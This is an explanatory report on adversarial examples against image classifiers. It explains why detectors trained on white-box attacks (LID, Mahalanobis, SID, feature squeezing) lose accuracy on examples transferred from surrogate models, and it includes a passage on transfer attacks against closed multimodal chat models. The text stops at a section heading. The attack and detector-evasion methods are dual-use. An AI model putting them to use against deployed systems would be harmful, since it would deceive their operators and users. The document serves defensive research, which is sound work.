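# Detecting black-box adversarial examples: why detectors built for white-box attacks miss transferred ones, and whether detection adds to adversarial training

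## What is an attack without gradients, and what is a detector meant to do about it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels the altered copy, even though a person sees no difference between the two. One family of defences trains the model to classify altered inputs correctly. The other adds a detector, a test that flags an input as adversarial so that the system can refuse it. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, pointed out that designers of detectors had mostly assumed an attacker with full access to the model. An outsider usually lacks that access and has to make the altered input some other way.

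### How a small change flips a label

Training a classifier means nudging its weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and nudge the image instead, in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

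x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then moves every value up or down by ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, usually a fraction of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, so 8/255 allows a shift of eight steps. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the budget as a cap on the change to each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

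A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common test set of 32 × 32 colour images, has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and a certain cat picture scores +2. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, lowers the values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights by that amount. Each shift lowers the score by only about 0.0016, but all 3,072 together lower it by 4.8, to −2.8, so the model answers "dog". Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the score by about 0.09. In general, the attack moves the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of their weights, so its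 effect grows with the number of values even though the change to each stays the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for FGSM to work. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

The toy model also shows how an attacker might succeed without the right gradient. Suppose the attacker takes the signs from another classifier, and they match the true ones at three out of four pixel values. The changes at the mismatched quarter cancel a third of the effect of the others, but the score still falls by 2.4, which is enough for the model to label the cat a dog. Goodfellow and colleagues offered linearity as an explanation for why one altered image often fools models with different architectures and training data.

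Other attacks refine FGSM's single step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each one to keep it within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. PGD works much like BIM but commonly starts from a random point inside the budget. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), has no fixed budget. It treats the model as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to seek both a small change and a wrong answer, and the attacker can set how confident the wrong answer should be. AutoAttack, from *Reliable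 evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs two versions of PGD and two other attacks with fixed settings, and succeeds on an image if any of the four does.

Kurakin and colleagues note that none of the fixed-budget attacks is certain to work on a given image, and they call every image their methods produce "adversarial" whether or not the model misclassifies it. Many later papers use the word the same way, which affects the count of adversarial images a detector missed.

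### What the attacker holds

All the formulas above need the gradient of some model. The target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. If the attacker has its weights, and so can compute its gradients, the attack is white-box. Otherwise the attack is black-box, and the attacker has two options.

| Attack | What the attacker holds | Contact with the target model while making the example |
|---|---|---|
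| White-box | The target model's weights and gradients | None needed |
| Transfer | A surrogate model with its weights and gradients | None |
| Query, score-based | The target model's confidence in each class, for any input submitted | Many queries |
| Query, decision-based | The target model's final label only | Many queries |

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient method on a surrogate model, which does the same task as the target and is fully open to the attacker, and then submits the result to the target. White-box and black-box therefore describe the attacker's access to the target model, and the same PGD code can produce either a white-box example or a transferred one. Attackers who intend to transfer usually try to keep the perturbation from fitting one surrogate too closely, for example by randomly resizing the image between steps or using several surrogates at once.

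A query attack works without the model's gradients. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, describes two versions. If the model returns scores, the attacker starts from the clean image and keeps changes that shrink the gap between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival. If the model returns only labels, the attacker starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, checking at each step that the model still gets it wrong.

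An outsider attacking a commercial model normally has only these two routes, query attacks and transfer attacks, because the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access only to the outputs. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on defence against transfer attacks, notes that the operator can also return labels without scores, limit the rate of queries, and watch for suspicious patterns in them. Query attacks are vulnerable to this monitoring because their successive queries are near-duplicates, as *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out. Transfer attacks don't produce this pattern. If a company deploys a publicly released model unchanged, however, every attacker has access to the gradients.

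Researchers disagree somewhat over how much the distinction matters. Sitawarin and colleagues call the white-box assumption unrealistic. Carlini and Wagner had called it "conservative and realistic", arguing that an attacker with query access can train a substitute for the target model, attack the substitute, and transfer the result. This argument is reasonable for fooling classifiers but much weaker for evading detectors, because an example made on a substitute may fool the target model and still leave different traces in it from one made with the target's own gradients. A detector tuned to the traces of white-box examples may therefore miss transferred ones.

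Transferred attacks work against current commercial systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on chat models that accept images. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of pictures and altered the first of each pair, within a budget of 16/255, until five open surrogate models represented it much like the second. They then asked closed models to describe the altered picture. In tests in August 2026, the attack succeeded on 61.4% of pairs against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, 75.6% against Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5 and 81.2% against Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash. In a smaller test on six earlier commercial models, cleaning the image first with filters such as JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 68.8%.

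Those rates depend on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate how closely the description of the altered picture matched that of the second picture, and counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests a different attack on somewhat older closed models with a threshold of 0.9, and its best method succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time. So an attacker can often make a closed model name the wrong subject, but can seldom make it give the full description the attacker wants. For many purposes the wrong subject is enough. In one demonstration in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026), three commercial chat models, used through their ordinary browser pages, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

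These are harder targets than those in most detector research, which uses classifiers with a fixed list of labels and images as small as CIFAR-10's. The attacks on them still show that keeping the weights secret is not enough alone to protect a model.

### The right answer, or no answer

Adversarial training tries to make the model answer correctly in spite of the attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

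min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ with the highest loss L among those the budget S allows. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower that worst-case loss on average over the data. In practice the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and trains on the results. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against transfer attacks, which they treat as the weaker threat. A developer worried mainly about outsiders can instead use black-box adversarial training, which trains on examples made on other models.

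Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and colleagues compared models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. An undefended model classified 80.4% of unaltered images correctly, while the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture classified 63.0% correctly. Under the strongest transfer attack they could assemble from 24 public models, the undefended model's accuracy fell to zero and the adversarially trained model's fell to 36.2%.

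A detector leaves the target model unchanged. It computes a score for each input, and the system refuses the input if the score passes a threshold and otherwise returns the model's answer. The attacker must therefore alter an input so that it gets past the detector and also makes the model wrong. Such an input is an undetected harmful example. An altered input that gets past the detector does no damage if the model classifies it correctly.

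Refusing a suspicious input is a weaker goal than classifying it correctly. Refusal works well for face login, where the system can ask for another photograph, but poorly for a moving car, which still has to act. The detector will also turn away some honest users. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue for combining detection with adversarial training, because adversarial training still leaves many attacks successful. Experiments are needed to show whether the detector catches those remaining attacks or mostly flags inputs that the trained model would have classified correctly anyway.

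### Scoring a detector

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, as *HAWKEYE* (2019), a paper on one such detector, points out.

If a detector gives three adversarial inputs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal ones scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, then at a threshold of 0.8 it flags one adversarial input and no normal ones. At 0.5 it flags two adversarial inputs and one normal one, and at 0.25 it flags all three adversarial inputs and two normal ones.

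Most papers summarise the whole trade-off in one number, the AUC, which is the area under the curve of detection rate plotted against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random normal one. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one adversarial and one normal input, so the AUC is 78%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

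AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it can make them look better than they would be in practice, because it includes thresholds that no operator would use. Two detectors with the same AUC may differ a good deal at the low false alarm rates that a busy service needs. A service that receives a million legitimate images a day would reject 50,000 of them at a 5% false alarm rate.

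### Two meanings of "black-box detection"

The literature uses "black-box detection" to mean two different things. Gao and colleagues mean the detection of black-box attacks. In their definition, the defender trains the detector on white-box examples, made on the target model, and then tests it on examples made on a different model. Han and colleagues mean detection by a detector that has access only to the target model's outputs. They consider a detector white-box if it reads the model's internal layers or is trained on examples made with the model's gradients.

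The two senses of "black-box" detector are independent. A detector that reads internal layers is white-box in Han and colleagues' sense, yet Gao and colleagues test several such detectors on black-box attacks. Feature squeezing, which compares the model's answers before and after simplifying the image, needs only outputs, so it is black-box in Han and colleagues' sense even if a researcher tests it only on white-box attacks. A detector can therefore be called "black-box" without having been tested on any transferred examples. From here on, this report uses the phrase in Gao and colleagues' sense.

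Their paper also calls the surrogate the "threat model", but security researchers, including Sitawarin and colleagues, use that term for the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do.

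## What do detectors built for white-box attacks measure?

A trained classifier processes an image in layers. Each layer computes numbers called activations, and the last layer outputs a probability for each class. An adversarial image that looks normal to a person may still produce unusual activations, or an output that shifts too easily when the image or the classifier changes slightly. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the Mahalanobis detector compare an input's activations with those of normal images. The sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID) compares the target model's output with a second classifier's, and feature squeezing compares the target model's outputs for the image and a simplified copy of it.

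### The dimension of a neighbourhood

If 10 data points lie within distance 1 of some point and 20 lie within distance 2, doubling the radius has doubled the count, as it would if the data lay along a line. The count would go from 10 to 40 if the data were spread over a flat surface, and from 10 to 80 if they filled a three-dimensional volume. The growth rate therefore gives the dimension of the data around that point. For the flat surface, it is ln(40/10) / ln(2/1) = 2.

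Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a detector in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They make the common assumption that natural images lie near low-dimensional surfaces in the space of possible pixel values. An attack can usually change every pixel value, so it tends to push the image slightly off its surface. The altered image's neighbours then come from several surfaces, and together they span more dimensions than any single surface does.

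To estimate the dimension around an input x, the detector finds its k nearest neighbours in a sample of normal images. With r₁ to r_k as their distances in increasing order, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

With k = 4 and neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the logarithms of the ratios to the largest distance are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, and the estimate is minus the inverse of the mean, or 1.7. For distances 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the logarithms are −0.357, −0.223, −0.105 and 0, the mean is −0.171, and the estimate is 5.8. The second estimate is higher because all the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance and none is close, which is typical of points in many dimensions.

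The LID estimate depends only on the ratios of the distances, so doubling all four leaves it unchanged, even though the data become sparser. LID can therefore separate points that density measures cannot. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours at the same average distance, but the LID estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

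To score an input, the detector passes it and 100 normal training images through the target model. At each layer, it estimates LID from the distances between the input's activations and those of the normal images. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues used the 20 nearest of the 100 images and a network with 26 layers by their count, which gave 26 estimates per input. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted to a number between 0 and 1, combined them into one score. Adversarial images became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and stood out most at the output. A sample of 100 is small for this estimator, and detection improved when Ma and colleagues used 1,000.

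### Distance from the nearest class

LID doesn't use the classes of the neighbouring images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do use the classes, and measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the nearest one. For a given layer, let f(x) be the activations of input x. The designer computes their average μ_c over the training images of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how much the activations vary around their class averages and how they vary with one another. The confidence score is

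M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. A very negative score means that the activations don't resemble those of any class, so the input is suspicious.

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where activations normally vary less. Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. One input differs from the class average by 2 in the first activation only, and another differs by 2 in the second only. Both are the same ordinary distance from the average, but with Σ⁻¹ their squared distances are (2/2)² = 1 and (2/0.5)² = 16.

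Computing the score amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that if the activations of every class were Gaussian with the same covariance, the formula for the class probabilities would have the same form as the usual last layer of a classifier. That doesn't prove that a trained network's activations are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they might be. They also give some evidence for it, which is that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the network itself.

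The detector refines this score in two ways. Before scoring an input, it shifts the input by a small step in the direction that raises M, using the sign of the gradient as FGSM does, but to make the input look more typical. It also calculates the score at several depths in the network and combines the results with a logistic regression. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of these steps on a related task, detecting photographs of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no class for them. At a threshold that rejected 5% of normal images, the refinements raised the share of house numbers caught from 54.5% to 96.4%, while the AUC rose only from 93.9% to 99.1%.

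### A second classifier with a different boundary

SID tests how stable the target model's answer is. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of images where its answer switches from one class to another. Some parts are nearly flat and others bend sharply. *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (Tian et al., 2021) found that shifting the sharply bent parts has little effect on normal images but a large effect on adversarial ones.

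SID exploits this by adding a second classifier for the same task, which Tian and colleagues call the dual classifier. It receives the image through a wavelet transform, which separates coarse shapes from fine detail. Han and colleagues describe the two decision boundaries as similar in most places but different where the target model's boundary bends sharply. An attacker who works on pixel values against the target model fits the perturbation to that boundary. If the resulting wrong answer depends on one of the sharp bends, the second classifier may not give the same answer.

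The detector's input is the difference between the target model's outputs and the dual classifier's. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird. For a normal cat picture, the target model gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the dual classifier gives 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03. The differences are 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01. For an adversarial cat picture, the target model gives 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, while the dual classifier gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The differences are −0.50, 0.55 and −0.05. A separate small classifier, trained on many such lists of differences, classifies the picture as normal or adversarial.

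The dual classifier in this example classifies the animal correctly, but SID doesn't require that. If the dual classifier instead predicted "dog" with a probability of 0.55, the differences would still be much larger than for the normal picture.

### Training on normal, noisy and adversarial inputs

LID, Mahalanobis and SID each turn an image into a short list of numbers, and a trained detector then has to learn which lists are suspicious. The recipe is much the same for all three:

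1. Take normal images that the target model classifies correctly.
2. Run a white-box attack on the target model to make an adversarial copy of each.
3. Add random noise to each normal image, of about the same size as the adversarial perturbation, to make a noisy copy.
4. Compute the detector's list of numbers for all three versions.
5. Train the detector to separate the adversarial versions from the others.

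The noisy copies are there because a classifier should tolerate random noise, so the detector shouldn't flag a noisy image. They also prevent the detector from succeeding merely by responding to any disturbance in the image. LID's logistic regression puts normal and noisy images together in one class, whereas SID's detector learns normal, noisy and adversarial images as three classes.

Adversarial examples determine only part of these detectors. The Mahalanobis detector computes its class averages and covariance from ordinary training data, and uses adversarial examples only to set the layer weights and the size of the nudge. LID uses them to set its weights and choose k. But the weights determine which layers count and whether a high score in a layer is evidence for or against an attack, and the right choice can differ between attacks.

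For comparison, Ma and colleagues tested an older detector that switches off random parts of the network, repeats the classification many times, and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of attack. Trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, it reached an AUC of 91.3% on an optimisation attack of the Carlini-Wagner type. Against a version of BIM that always took 50 steps, its AUC was 2.65%, so it nearly always ranked the normal image as more suspicious than the adversarial one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the 50 steps carried the images far beyond the decision boundary, where the network's wrong answers were steadier than its right answers on normal images.

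LID generalised better to attacks it had not been trained on. When trained only on FGSM, it had an AUC of 91.6% on the 50-step BIM and 93.3% on the optimisation attack, compared with 99.8% and 98.9% when it was trained and tested on the same attack. Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a ResNet, a common type of deep network. Training on FGSM instead of the attack used in testing lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUC from 95.8% to 93.9% on Carlini-Wagner examples, and from 91.6% to 78.1% on DeepFool examples.

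Both papers present these results as evidence that the detectors generalise to unknown attacks. Gao and colleagues object that the unknown attacks in such tests still use the target model's gradients, so they differ from the known attacks only in method.

### The same image, simplified

Feature squeezing requires no such training. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe in *Feature Squeezing* that digital images carry far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the excess. They remove some of the detail and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. If it does, the original prediction probably depended on a perturbation.

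One of their "squeezers" reduces the number of brightness levels. Standard images use 8 bits per colour value. To reduce this to i bits, the squeezer scales each value to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 5 bits, the remaining levels are about eight original steps apart, so rounding usually removes a change of one step, but a change of eight steps almost always survives. Another squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated odd pixels. A third, non-local smoothing, averages similar patches from a wide area of the image.

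The score for one squeezer is the sum of the absolute differences between the target model's probabilities before and after squeezing. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of one class before squeezing and of a different class after. Suppose the model gives the adversarial cat picture probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 before smoothing, and 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 after. The score is 0.60 + 0.60 + 0 = 1.20. Xu and colleagues run several squeezers and keep the highest score, because different squeezers undo different attacks. Their threshold on CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the system would reject this picture.

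Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only normal images, so that at most 5% of those images exceed it. Adversarial examples still influenced the design, because the team tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that did best across all their attacks.

The detector's performance depends heavily on the choice of squeezer. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a badly built one may enlarge the perturbation or ruin normal images. Reducing handwritten digits to pure black and white barely affected the classifier, and this squeezer alone let the detector catch 90% of successful attacks. Doing the same to each colour channel of CIFAR-10 images changed the classifier's outputs on normal images so much that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997 out of 2, and the detector caught only 1.3%.

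*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on detection in vision sensors, still lists feature squeezing among methods that detect adversarial examples by their instability under harmless changes to the image. It criticizes most of these methods for using only a few measures of instability and ignoring the meaning of the scene.

### The original white-box results

The published results on white-box attacks were high but inconsistent. Ma and colleagues tested LID on CIFAR-10 with their own network, and Lee and colleagues retested it on a ResNet alongside their Mahalanobis detector. In each case below, the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

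| AUC on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, Ma and colleagues | 82.4% | 99.8% | Not tested | 98.9% |
| LID, Lee and colleagues | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |

The two rows for LID differ on which attack is harder to detect. In Ma and colleagues' tests, FGSM was difficult and the Carlini-Wagner type was easy, while in Lee and colleagues' tests the reverse was true. Ma and colleagues' network classified 84.6% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 93.7% for Lee and colleagues' ResNet. The attack settings also differed. The BIM figure in the first row is for the 50-step version, and LID's AUC was only 82.5% when BIM stopped as soon as the label changed. A single AUC for a detector therefore means little without the network and the attack settings.

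The results were similar on the other datasets in these papers. LID's AUC on the optimisation attack was 99.2% for handwritten digits and 97.6% for house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, Lee and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 91.8% and LID had 78.7% against Carlini-Wagner examples on the ResNet.

Xu and colleagues reported detection rates at a fixed threshold, counting only attacks that had fooled the target model. Their best combinations caught 98.2% of these on handwritten digits, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, with false alarm rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. They tested only about 50 images per attack, so the figures for single attacks are rough.

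Detection also varied widely by attack, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 98% to 100% of the Carlini-Wagner examples but only 20.8% of the FGSM examples and 55.0% of the BIM examples, although FGSM and BIM are older and simpler attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that these two attacks make larger changes, which squeezing cannot undo. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.008 for BIM and at least 0.012 for the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack designed to keep that quantity small. BIM's total change was also smaller than that version's, yet feature squeezing caught nearly all the Carlini-Wagner examples, so the type of perturbation must matter as well as its size.

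Tian and colleagues reported that SID outperformed LID, the Mahalanobis detector and feature squeezing, most clearly against small perturbations. Gao and colleagues later tested LID, Mahalanobis and SID on white-box examples and obtained average AUCs of 76.8%, 87.7% and 89.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 67.5%, 82.3% and 80.7%, with Mahalanobis slightly ahead of SID. These averages cover detectors trained on six different attacks, so they do not directly replicate the earlier experiments, but they are a better baseline than the original papers' 99% figures for judging how much worse the detectors do on transferred examples.

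Most of these tests assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector. Xu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who tries to fool the model while keeping the squeezing score low. On handwritten digits, this attacker succeeded on 68% of images when the changes were unlimited, but many of the altered images were hard to recognise. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%.

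Ma and colleagues ran a similar test against LID, in which the attacker tried to lower the estimate at the layer just before the output. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images, even when the detector used only that layer. In both cases the detector's designers ran the attack, and it may have failed because it was weak.

### What each detector takes from the target model

Gao and colleagues note that such detectors depend on the target model for both the adversarial examples used in training and the activations used to compute the detector's score. Detectors differ in how much they depend on it for each.

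| Detector | Adversarial examples for training | What it takes from the target model for each input |
|---|---|---|
| LID | Made on the target model | Activations at every layer |
| Mahalanobis | Made on the target model | Activations at several depths, and gradients for the nudge |
| SID | Made on the target model | Outputs, to compare with those of the second classifier |
| Feature squeezing | None for the threshold | Outputs for the image and for each simplified copy |

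Han and colleagues class SID with LID as a white-box detector, but SID needs only the target model's outputs to judge an input. It depends on the inside of the model only during training, when the designer needs the target's gradients to make adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues count SID among the detectors that rely on activations, which is true only if a model's outputs count as its last layer's activations.

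An operator who replaces the target model must update each detector differently. LID requires attacking the new model, computing new activations and fitting new weights. The Mahalanobis detector requires the same steps, plus new class averages and a new covariance matrix. SID needs new adversarial examples and a new comparison with the second classifier. For feature squeezing, the operator can keep the squeezers and reset the threshold on normal images, though the best combination of squeezers may have changed.

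Feature squeezing is also the only one of these detectors that an outside company could add to a model without seeing its weights, provided the model returns probabilities and not just a label. It requires extra computation, since using three squeezers means running the target model four times for every input. Gao and colleagues' own detector, which compares an image with its reconstruction, can use activations from a different network instead of the target model.

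## How much worse do they detect examples made on another model?

Gao and colleagues tested LID, the Mahalanobis detector and SID on examples made on four kinds of surrogate. The detectors had been trained on white-box examples, as usual. Their average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell by 17 points for LID, 22 for SID and 23 for Mahalanobis. But the falls vary so much with the surrogate and the attack used in training that these averages are a poor guide to any single detector.

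### Five sources of test examples

The target model is a ResNet18 trained only on unaltered images (natural training). For each detection method, Gao and colleagues trained six detectors, each on a different attack: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and two versions of PGD. One version of PGD caps the change to each pixel value, and the other caps the length of the whole perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

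The test examples were made on the target or on one of four kinds of surrogate. The first kind was a single naturally trained model, either a VGG16 or a WideResNet28, both of which differ from the target in architecture. The second was a single adversarially trained ResNet18, the same architecture as the target. The other two were ensembles of a VGG16 and a WideResNet28, one trained naturally and the other adversarially. An attacker using an ensemble looks for one perturbation that fools every member, hoping it will also fool a model outside the ensemble.

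Each figure below is the average AUC of six detectors.

| Source of the test examples | LID, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | SID, CIFAR-10 | LID, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 | SID, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model (white-box) | 76.75% | 87.67% | 89.02% | 67.53% | 82.32% | 80.70% |
| One surrogate, natural training | 71.19% | 80.32% | 79.69% | 65.05% | 74.97% | 80.17% |
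| One surrogate, adversarial training | 57.32% | 60.40% | 57.98% | 49.24% | 59.02% | 66.01% |
| Ensemble, natural training | 59.94% | 70.77% | 77.14% | 52.12% | 63.04% | 72.27% |
| Ensemble, adversarial training | 50.89% | 48.39% | 54.78% | 53.53% | 61.09% | 63.79% |

When the surrogate was naturally trained and had a different architecture, the detectors lost 6 to 9 points on CIFAR-10, and SID lost almost nothing on CIFAR-100. When the surrogate was adversarially trained, they lost 19 to 31 points on CIFAR-10, even though it had the same architecture as the target. The surrogate's training therefore matters more here than its architecture. The experiment didn't test the smallest change, a naturally trained ResNet18 with different starting weights, so it can't show how much of the drop would come simply from using a different model.

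Mahalanobis averages 48.39% on the adversarially trained ensemble, which is close to guessing, but its six detectors range from 38.5% to 54.1%. The detector trained on Carlini-Wagner examples has the lowest figure, which is worse than guessing. The operator can't fix this by reversing the detector's score, because the unreversed score works well on white-box examples, with an AUC of 89.6%.

### The attack used in training

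Gao and colleagues write that all the detectors get worse in the black-box settings, but their detailed results contain many exceptions. They tested 36 detectors, six for each of three methods on each of two datasets. With a single naturally trained surrogate, ten of the 36 had a higher AUC than on white-box examples, and those ten include every detector trained on FGSM. The CIFAR-10 results show this pattern, with the white-box AUC before each arrow and the AUC for the naturally trained surrogates after it.

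| Attack used to train the detector | LID | Mahalanobis | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.5% → 82.2% | 79.4% → 87.6% | 85.9% → 86.7% |
| BIM | 78.7% → 73.3% | 89.1% → 81.4% | 86.0% → 73.8% |
| PGD, cap on total length | 74.4% → 54.6% | 89.7% → 74.8% | 91.0% → 75.9% |
| PGD, cap on each pixel value | 72.0% → 51.3% | 86.1% → 67.5% | 89.2% → 71.8% |
| DeepFool | 81.0% → 80.9% | 92.2% → 82.8% | 91.7% → 84.2% |
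| Carlini-Wagner | 80.9% → 85.1% | 89.6% → 87.8% | 90.3% → 85.7% |

The two PGD-trained LID detectors lose about 20 points, but gains of up to 9 points in other LID detectors keep the average drop below 6. A PGD-trained LID detector is close to useless against examples made on these surrogate models, while an FGSM-trained one works better than it did on the attack it was trained on. On CIFAR-100, the FGSM-trained SID detector improved even more, from 67.7% to 87.0%.

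An operator who happened to train on the right attack would get a detector with an AUC of 85% to 88% from any of the three methods. But the right attack for one dataset can be a bad choice for another. Against the adversarially trained ensemble, training on DeepFool gave the best LID detector on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 64.6%. On CIFAR-100, the LID detector trained on DeepFool had an AUC of 38.2% against the same ensemble.

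All 36 detectors did worse on examples from the single adversarially trained surrogate than on white-box examples, which makes this the firmest result in the paper. An attacker can use such a surrogate, but it is a good choice only if enough of its examples fool the target, and Gao and colleagues don't report how many do.

### Are ensembles harder to detect?

The results for ensembles are harder to interpret because the test attack changes along with the surrogate. The white-box and single-surrogate tests use all six attacks, but the ensemble tests use only PGD with a cap on each pixel value. If a detector trained on DeepFool fails on an ensemble's examples, the cause could therefore be the different model or the different attack.

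The detectors trained on this same version of PGD give a cleaner comparison. The ensemble tests use the attack they were trained on, so an unfamiliar method can't explain a low AUC.

| Source of the test examples | LID, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | SID, CIFAR-10 | LID, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 | SID, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model (white-box) | 72.0% | 86.1% | 89.2% | 63.8% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
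| One surrogate, natural training | 51.3% | 67.5% | 71.8% | 43.5% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| One surrogate, adversarial training | 51.4% | 60.3% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 58.8% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble, natural training | 46.9% | 61.8% | 73.6% | 60.1% | 66.8% | 76.8% |
| Ensemble, adversarial training | 47.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 71.8% | 65.8% | 76.8% |

On CIFAR-10, these detectors lose 17 to 21 points when the examples come from a single naturally trained surrogate, compared with 6 to 9 points in the overall averages. Replacing that surrogate with an ensemble changes the results little. LID and Mahalanobis lose another 4 to 6 points, and SID gains 2.

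On CIFAR-100, all three detectors do better on the ensembles than on the single surrogates, and SID comes within a point of its white-box AUC. The low averages for ensembles on that dataset come mostly from detectors trained on other attacks. LID's average of 53.53% on the adversarially trained ensemble combines three detectors near 71%, trained on BIM and PGD, with three near 36%, trained on FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-100, this mismatch between training and test attacks explains much of the greater degradation that Gao and colleagues attribute to ensembles.

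Even this comparison is imperfect, because the white-box row seems to average over all six test attacks, and a PGD-trained detector would probably do better on white-box PGD alone. Its performance may therefore drop more on the ensembles than the table shows, on both datasets.

### A surrogate that nearly copies the target

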